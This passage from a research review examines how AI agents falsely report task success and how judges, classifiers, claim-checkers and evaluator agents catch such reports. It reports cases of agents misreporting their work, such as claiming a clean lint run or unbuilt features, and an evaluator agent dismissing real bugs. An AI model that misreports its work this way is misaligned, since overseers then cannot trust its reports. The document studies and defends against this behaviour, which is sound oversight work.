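with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit tasks whose outcomes are already known. For GPT this reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The prompt had lowered GPT's estimates by about 12 points when they were 39 points too high, whereas the formula can lower them as far as the record requires. But it keeps the estimates in the same order (as long as $a$ is positive), so GPT was no better at telling which patches were bad.

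The 0.01 probably also makes the formula look more accurate than it is. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically miss the success rate by about four percentage points by chance alone. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the formula on any tasks they hadn't used to fit it.

The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. It reduced the share of failed patches given a success estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. A developer who rechecks every patch rated below 70% would therefore recheck 55% of the failed patches instead of 28%, along with more of the good ones. Some patches may have failed only because the tests were faulty. In the worst case, correcting for faulty tests would put Claude's true success rate at 52%, slightly above its average estimate of 47% in the bug-finding review.

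### A second model as judge

Companies that run many agents often use an LLM to judge which runs succeeded. Advani tested five LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 customer-service runs. He gave some judges a checklist, told others to go through the conversation turn by turn, and showed others only the customer's requests and the tool results. The best set-up, Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, had an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

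Advani attributes the judges' ratings to their reliance on confident wording. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed. The judges' main weakness was that they could barely tell successful runs from failed ones when both ended confidently.

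A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in a conversation and learns from labelled examples which ones are more common in false successes. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

Advani had labeled the false successes using phrases in the closing message, but the program must have learned more than those phrases. When he trained it on the conversations without their closing messages, its AUROC on a random sample fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

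The program is less useful to a company that hasn't yet labelled any of its own runs. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new setting brought the simplest version's AUROC back to 0.83. If 7% of the company's runs are false successes, it would have to check about 1,400 runs to find 100.

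Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 for the program on tasks in simulated personal apps, compared with 0.54 for the best judge. All of those runs failed, so the scores measure how well each identified the runs in which the agent claimed success. The agent had already written that claim in a database field, so it could be read directly.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, had more success with a very basic judge. After each simulated retail conversation, the agent's own model read up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether to reject the result. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct runs (17%), for less than a cent per run. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of failed runs rejected and the share of correct runs accepted, here 0.72. In a smaller airline test, the judge rejected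 the same share of failed runs but also 7 of 17 correct runs, for an AUROC of 0.60.

The retail result looks better than Advani's partly because the two tests differ. Advani left out failures the agent admitted. Zhang and colleagues treated any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, so their 61% may include admitted failures, which are easy to reject. Even with this advantage, nearly four in ten of the retail runs the judge accepted were wrong. A rejection comes after the agent has acted, so it can stop a company from recording the job as finished but can't reverse a refund.

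### Comparing each claim with the record

A model is less easily swayed by a report's general tone when it is asked whether a particular sentence in the report is true. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which splits a work report into claims and compares each one with the trajectory that preceded it. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and checks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, such as evidence about the wrong version of a program.

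They compared it with simply asking the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The researchers gave both methods the same reports and trajectories and scored each method on 2,356 claims. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Claim-by-claim detector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of about 484) | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
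| Sound claims flagged (of about 1,872) | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. The detector flagged the claim, while the plain request found nothing clearly wrong. The detector can also be too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file, the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

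These results don't contradict Advani's. Yang and colleagues used a much newer model, which probably matters a lot, because even their plain request had the equivalent of a 0.78 AUROC, well above the best of Advani's judges. The two studies also asked different questions. If a customer is owed a $60 refund and the agent pays $50 and reports paying $50, a detector of false claims should pass the report because it is true, but a judge of task completion should mark the task as failed.

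The evidence used in Yang and colleagues' test also favours the detector. Their annotators worked from the same records that the detector reads, and the scores leave out claims that those records couldn't settle, so a careful reader could have found every unfaithful claim in the test. In Advani's tests, the final state of a database determined which runs had failed, and the conversation may not reveal the mistake.

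The 87% may not hold elsewhere, because both the error categories and the test reports came from SWE-chat. They came from different sessions, but the developers had all chosen to share their logs, and the agents and kinds of work were similar. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share mistakes, and that the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the categories rather than the rest of the procedure. A fairer test would use private company projects and annotators who had never seen the categories.

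### Reports that show their evidence

A detector has to search a long trajectory for the evidence behind each claim, and a reader has even less time to do so. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that agents attach the evidence themselves. For each important claim, the agent would state which version of the work the claim is about, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unchecked.

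In one session, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and reported "All clean." It had filtered the output down to one line, which gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). That line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. If the agent had printed the line next to its claim, the user could have seen that the line didn't support the claim.

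Nobody has tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions. Readers might skip the evidence, or trust a claim more because it has a citation. Agents could also learn to hedge everything. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by writing three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, and checking that only the accurate one scores well.

Some checks use evidence that the agent doesn't select. After a file review, a developer could compare the folder with the agent's tool records, as Smyth and colleagues did, and list the unread files under the agent's report. Readers could then see whether the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything.

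### Letting someone else look at the result

A stricter design does not act on an agent's claim of progress until something other than the agent confirms it. *Gamma* (2026) describes a robot system in which a verifier compares such claims with camera images. The verifier can accept, correct or reject a claim, or it can wait while the robot continues the previous step and then check again. In one drawing task, a model reported a clockwise stroke, but the ink curved the other way at 61 of 65 points.

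Checks that inspect stored data also need testing. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a simulated task counts as complete only if the stored data show that both of its steps ran with valid inputs. The second step requires an identifier produced by the first, so an agent can't skip the first step. The researchers still had to rebuild the simulation three times after finding defects in it.

A customer who can see the result may provide a similar check without extra work. In Advani's airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem is gone. Only 15 of 442 telecom failures (3%) were false successes, compared with nearly half in the other two settings. This may be because, if the agent says a phone works and the customer can see that it doesn't, the conversation continues until the agent fixes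 the phone or gives up.

But telecom was the only setting where the customer could see the result, and the work also differs, since troubleshooting a device is unlike changing a booking. Advani's phrase search could also have missed some telecom claims, because several of its phrases concern refunds, orders and reservations, and an agent might just say that the signal should be back. His search left 18% of the telecom failures unclassified. Even if all of those were false successes, the rate would be about 21%, less than half the rate in the other settings. The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Researchers could settle it by running the same telecom tasks with and without a customer who can see the result.

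### Separate evaluator agents

When no customer is available, developers can have another agent use the product. A developer at Anthropic describes doing this in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). A planning agent turned a one-sentence request into a specification, a second agent wrote the program in stages, and an evaluator agent tested each stage.

Before coding began, the second agent and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one stage of a program for making video games, they listed 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and failed the stage if any grade fell below a fixed threshold. Agreeing on criteria first stops an agent from deciding that whatever it has built is what it meant to build. The criteria can still be incomplete, like any set of tests, because both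 agents may overlook a requirement.

The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, and its tests tended to be superficial. The developer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts they disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. The developer found this much easier than getting an agent to criticize its own work.

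When a single agent built the game program, the characters didn't respond to the controls. All three agents together built a playable version, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This was a single comparison judged by the system's designer, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

In a later build with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator tested a music program only after the coding agent had handed it over. It found a recording button that switched on and off but captured no sound. A reviewer who only looked at the screen could easily have believed a false report that the recorder worked. The build took about four hours and $124. The developer found the evaluator an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

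### How many reports does a reviewer have to read?

Most of these checks only flag suspicious reports, and somebody then has to read them. Let $q$ be the share of completion claims that are false, $c$ the share of false claims that the check flags, and $a$ the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The number of flagged reports a reviewer reads for each false claim is

$$1 + \frac{(1-q)\,a}{q\,c}.$$

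Suppose a company receives 1,000 completion claims and 70 are false. The table applies the published error rates to that mix.

| How the company picks reports | Reports to read | False claims among them | Reports read per false claim | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 100 | 7 | 14 | 63 |
| Advani's best LLM judge | 80 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| Zhang and colleagues' judge, retail rates | 204 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
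| Advani's word-counting program | 100 | 50 | 2 | 20 |

Advani's comparison makes his LLM judge look more reliable than this, with 58% of its flags correct. His figures imply that about 45% of the runs he tested it on were false successes, compared with 7% of those he used for the word-counting program. At a rate of 7%, most of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The program would still perform much better, and it takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. Combining the two raised the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86.

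The same check produces a smaller share of false alarms when an agent makes false claims more often. If 46% of completion claims were false, a reviewer using Zhang and colleagues' judge would read about 1.3 flagged reports to find each false claim, instead of 5. As agents improve, false alarms will make up a growing share of the flags unless the checks improve too.

Yang and colleagues' detector flags single claims, so it doesn't belong in the table. A reviewer using it would check about 1.1 flagged claims for each unfaithful one she found, compared with about five if she checked claims at random. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful instead of about 20%, she would check 1.5 flagged claims for each unfaithful one.

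If a reviewer's time costs $10 per report, reading the reports flagged by the word-counting program is worthwhile when a missed false claim would cost more than $20. For reports flagged by the LLM judge, the threshold is about $90. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer recognizes every false claim she reads. If she recognizes only half, the share of errors that people find when inspecting spreadsheets, they double.
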